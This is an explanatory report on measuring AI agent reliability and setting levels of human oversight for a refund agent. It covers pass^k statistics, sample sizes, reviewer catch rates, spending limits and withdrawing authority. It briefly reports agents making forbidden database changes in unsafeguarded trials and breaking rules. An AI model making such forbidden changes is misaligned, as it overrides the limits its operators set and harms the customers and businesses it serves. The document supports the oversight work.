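| Pattern | Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest |
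| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Agent B is easier to manage because the marketplace can find out which disputes it gets wrong and send those to staff, while Agent A could get any dispute wrong. But each agent makes about 100 mistakes in 1,000 different disputes, so the average error rate still determines how much the mistakes cost. pass^k matters most when the same task recurs, or when two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer.

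Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that pass^k is easy to overestimate from a few runs. If an agent succeeds at a task in nine runs out of ten, only half of the possible sets of five runs leave out the failed one, so the unbiased estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Raising 0.9 to the fifth power would instead give 59%. For a whole benchmark, one should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results.

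In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, running each model 20 times per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. The gap was wider for consistent success, with Opus 5 passing 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times and Kimi-K3 only 17.6%. Opus 5 therefore looks more like agent B, because with a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

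The more consistent agent isn't always the better choice. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark with five runs per task, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so on nine. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of all runs and Astra in 23.4%, so Opus 5.5 was slightly the better bet for one attempt at an unfamiliar task. Astra's consistency helps mainly people who already know which tasks it can do, although the paper suggests more broadly that someone who needs a single attempt to be right would value it.

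### What a clean test can show

An agent that handles 16 of 20 disputes correctly has an observed success rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

Even a perfect record leaves a lot of doubt about how often an agent fails. If it fails in a share f of cases, the probability of n cases without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. Twenty cases without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%.

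The number of cases needed depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the agent saves $4 on each dispute, and a serious failure costs $500. Then:

average gain per case = 4 − 500 × f

The agent pays for itself only if f is below 0.8%. Setting 3/n equal to 0.008 gives n = 375, so the marketplace needs about 375 clean cases before it can be reasonably confident of not losing money.

A good agent could easily miss this target. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.4% would save $2 per case on average, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 375 cases without a failure. To reach the same conclusion while allowing one failure, the marketplace needs about 593 cases, and to allow two it needs about 787. It should decide how many failures to allow before the test begins, because extending the test after every failure gives a bad agent extra chances to pass.

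The calculation assumes that employees never make a $500 mistake, that graders notice every failure, and that failures cost $500 on average. If employees make such a mistake in 0.5% of cases, the agent breaks even at a failure rate of 1.3%. If one failure in a hundred costs $100,000 and the rest cost $500, the average is about $1,500, and the marketplace needs about 1,120 clean cases.

Above all, it assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. If none of the 375 disputes contains a forged receipt, a clean record says nothing about forged receipts. Running the same cases again doesn't help with this, and Milletarì and Kundu show how little it adds in general. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

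variance = (v + q/N) / M

Here v measures how much the agent's true success rate differs between tasks, and q measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Adding more tasks shrinks both parts of the error, but adding more runs per task shrinks only the second. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error of the average was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

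The marketplace should therefore run the agent once on each of 375 different disputes. It can then rerun a few dozen of them ten times each to see whether the agent's failures follow a pattern.

### Whether reliability has kept up with ability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from ability. It takes four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and defines twelve measures.

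| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Five runs of each task, comparing results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Whether small changes cause failures | Reworded requests, broken tools, and renamed or reordered data |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence shows when it will fail | Comparison of its stated confidence with its results |
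| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are | A model judge that looks for violations and rates them |

One measure of how consistent an agent's results are on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The score is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails, so it means little without the success rate.

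The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Reliability improved far less than accuracy over that period, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general assistant tasks. Newer models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately, but their results were still inconsistent. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when a customer reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

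The study used only 26 airline tasks and one harness for each benchmark. Its overall reliability score averages three dimensions with equal weights, and different weights might give a different trend. The score leaves out safety so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

More recent results are mixed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested long chains of software requests in which each step depends on earlier ones. The leading models' scores fell only 1.8 to 3.8 points between pass^1 and pass^5, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell 26.3. By contrast, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 tasks five times with a Claude Sonnet agent, which passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

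Differences in task difficulty probably explain much of the disagreement. A model that can solve nearly every task in a set has little room to be inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they say no current agent is close to that on realistic work. Reliability may therefore look almost solved on one benchmark and poor on a harder one, so a buyer has to measure it on the work the agent would do.

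Training can make an agent more consistent. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on the 507 business tasks from 52% to 61%, but Milletarì and Kundu found no clear change in the share of tasks it solved at least once in five runs. The model had mostly become more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

### Four levels of authority

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does alone. If it fails unpredictably in 10% of cases, it may still be a useful assistant, but it is unfit to work unattended. For the refund agent, there are four natural levels:

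| Level | What happens | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | An employee decides, and consults the agent | Staff decide better or faster with the agent than without it |
| Draft | The agent writes a reply or a decision, and an employee corrects and sends it | Experts find few serious omissions, and correcting a draft takes less time than writing one |
| Act after approval | The agent prepares a payment, and the harness makes it once an employee agrees | Reviewers catch most of the wrong payments that a tester plants among real ones |
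| Act within limits | The agent pays by itself, up to a limit that the harness enforces | The failure rate is below the break-even point on several hundred varied cases, a live trial confirms it, and attempts to get past the limits fail |

The first level isn't automatically safe. Professional analysts in Anthropic's experiment mostly chose the option their agent favoured, so bad advice can do nearly as much harm as a bad action.

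An agent can have different levels of authority for different kinds of cases. In the conversations Im ran without safeguards, agents made a forbidden change to the database in 19.3% of airline cases but only 0.8% of retail cases. The overall rate, 11.1%, would have been a poor estimate for either. The marketplace might let its agent pay claims under $50 for damaged goods, draft decisions on larger ones, and only advise when the seller disputes what the customer says.

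Limits should cover total daily spending as well as each payment. If customers share a trick for getting refunds they aren't owed, a maximum of $50 per refund and $500 in total per day prevents the marketplace from losing more than that daily total. A spending limit doesn't prevent the agent from revealing someone's address, so the harness should also withhold any records the agent doesn't need.

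*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing begins. This makes it harder for a manager who has already announced the launch to decide after the tests that 1.5% is close enough to 0.8%. The paper also recommends keeping the measures separate, because otherwise a high score for solving problems could make up for a few forbidden payments.

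### Whether people can check the work

Requiring approval seems like a cautious compromise, but it works only if someone has time to read what they approve. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even for non-technical employees, reading all the output of their agents would take half the work week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

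| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

These figures are based on an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers could not keep up even if they read without stopping.

Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than most companies, and much of what they produce is code or working notes that nobody needs to read. The study therefore doesn't show that review is hopeless. But checking a decision takes longer than reading it, because the reviewer also has to look at the photographs and the courier's record.

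Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude sessions at Anthropic were waiting for a person for 80% of their elapsed time. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as for help with a cut finger.

The value of approval depends on the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, c:

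remaining failure rate = f × (1 − c)

If the agent makes a serious mistake in 3% of cases, reviewers have to catch 73% of these to bring the rate down to 0.8%. The marketplace can measure the catch rate, c, by planting 30 wrong payments among the real requests over several weeks and setting the harness to block them even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 22 of the 30, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 86%. The remaining failure rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.3%, so the marketplace would need either more planted cases or better reviewers.

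The simplest way to improve review is to give reviewers fewer cases. An employee who checks only the 40 riskiest of 200 weekly disputes can spend five times as long on each. Facts in the record, such as a high price or a disagreement between customer and seller, are a reasonable basis for choosing them. The agent's own confidence is useful only if a test shows that it is lower when the agent is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models had generally become better at matching their confidence to whether they were right on the airline tasks, but not on the general assistant tasks.

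### Monitoring and withdrawing authority

A test measures one model in one harness under one policy, so the marketplace should keep a fixed set of a few hundred disputes and rerun the agent on them whenever any of the three changes. A newer model may be worse at a particular job. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs, while the older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65%. An update that helps on average can also make a model worse at some tasks. The training that added nine points to Qwen3.8-27B's average also lowered its observed success rate on 126 of the 507 tasks, though some of those drops were probably due to chance.

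Rerunning old cases won't reveal new kinds of fraud or a change in what customers buy, so someone also has to check a random sample of live decisions. Suppose staff review 60 a week and act if they find two or more serious failures. If the true failure rate is still 0.4%, they will get a false alarm about once in 40 weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, they have about an 81% chance of catching it in the first week. A slow rise from 0.4% to 1% would take months to notice this way, even though that rise would be enough to lose money.

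Raising the alarm should have a consequence that the marketplace has settled in advance:

- After two serious failures in a week's sample, the agent goes back to acting only after approval.
- After an update, it stays at that level until it has passed the fixed set again.
- If it breaks a hard limit, or does anything that would have stopped the trial at once, it loses access to payments.

The agent gets its authority back only after someone has found the cause of the failure and the agent has passed new cases of the same kind. Otherwise, the agent could regain authority because a sample happens to contain no errors, and the failure may return.

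Withdrawal also requires people who can take over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* asks testers to report how long an agent takes to reach a safe state after a failure. The marketplace could switch off its agent on an ordinary workday and measure how quickly employees clear the queue. Taking over will get harder if the marketplace stops training new staff, because junior employees would normally become experienced reviewers in a few years. At Anthropic, the share of junior employees in technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

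### What the law requires

The duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on how a system is used. Emergency patient triage is listed as high-risk, so the Act's high-risk rules could cover the clinic's agent, but ordinary refunds and supplier contracts aren't on the list. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign competent, trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027 for uses such as triage, so the clinic should check which date is in force. A separate rule, starting August 2, 2026, requires AI systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

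The main American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary. It advises organisations to decide explicitly whether to deploy a system, test it before release and regularly afterwards, and have a way to switch it off if it doesn't perform as intended.

Ordinary law applies in the meantime. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.
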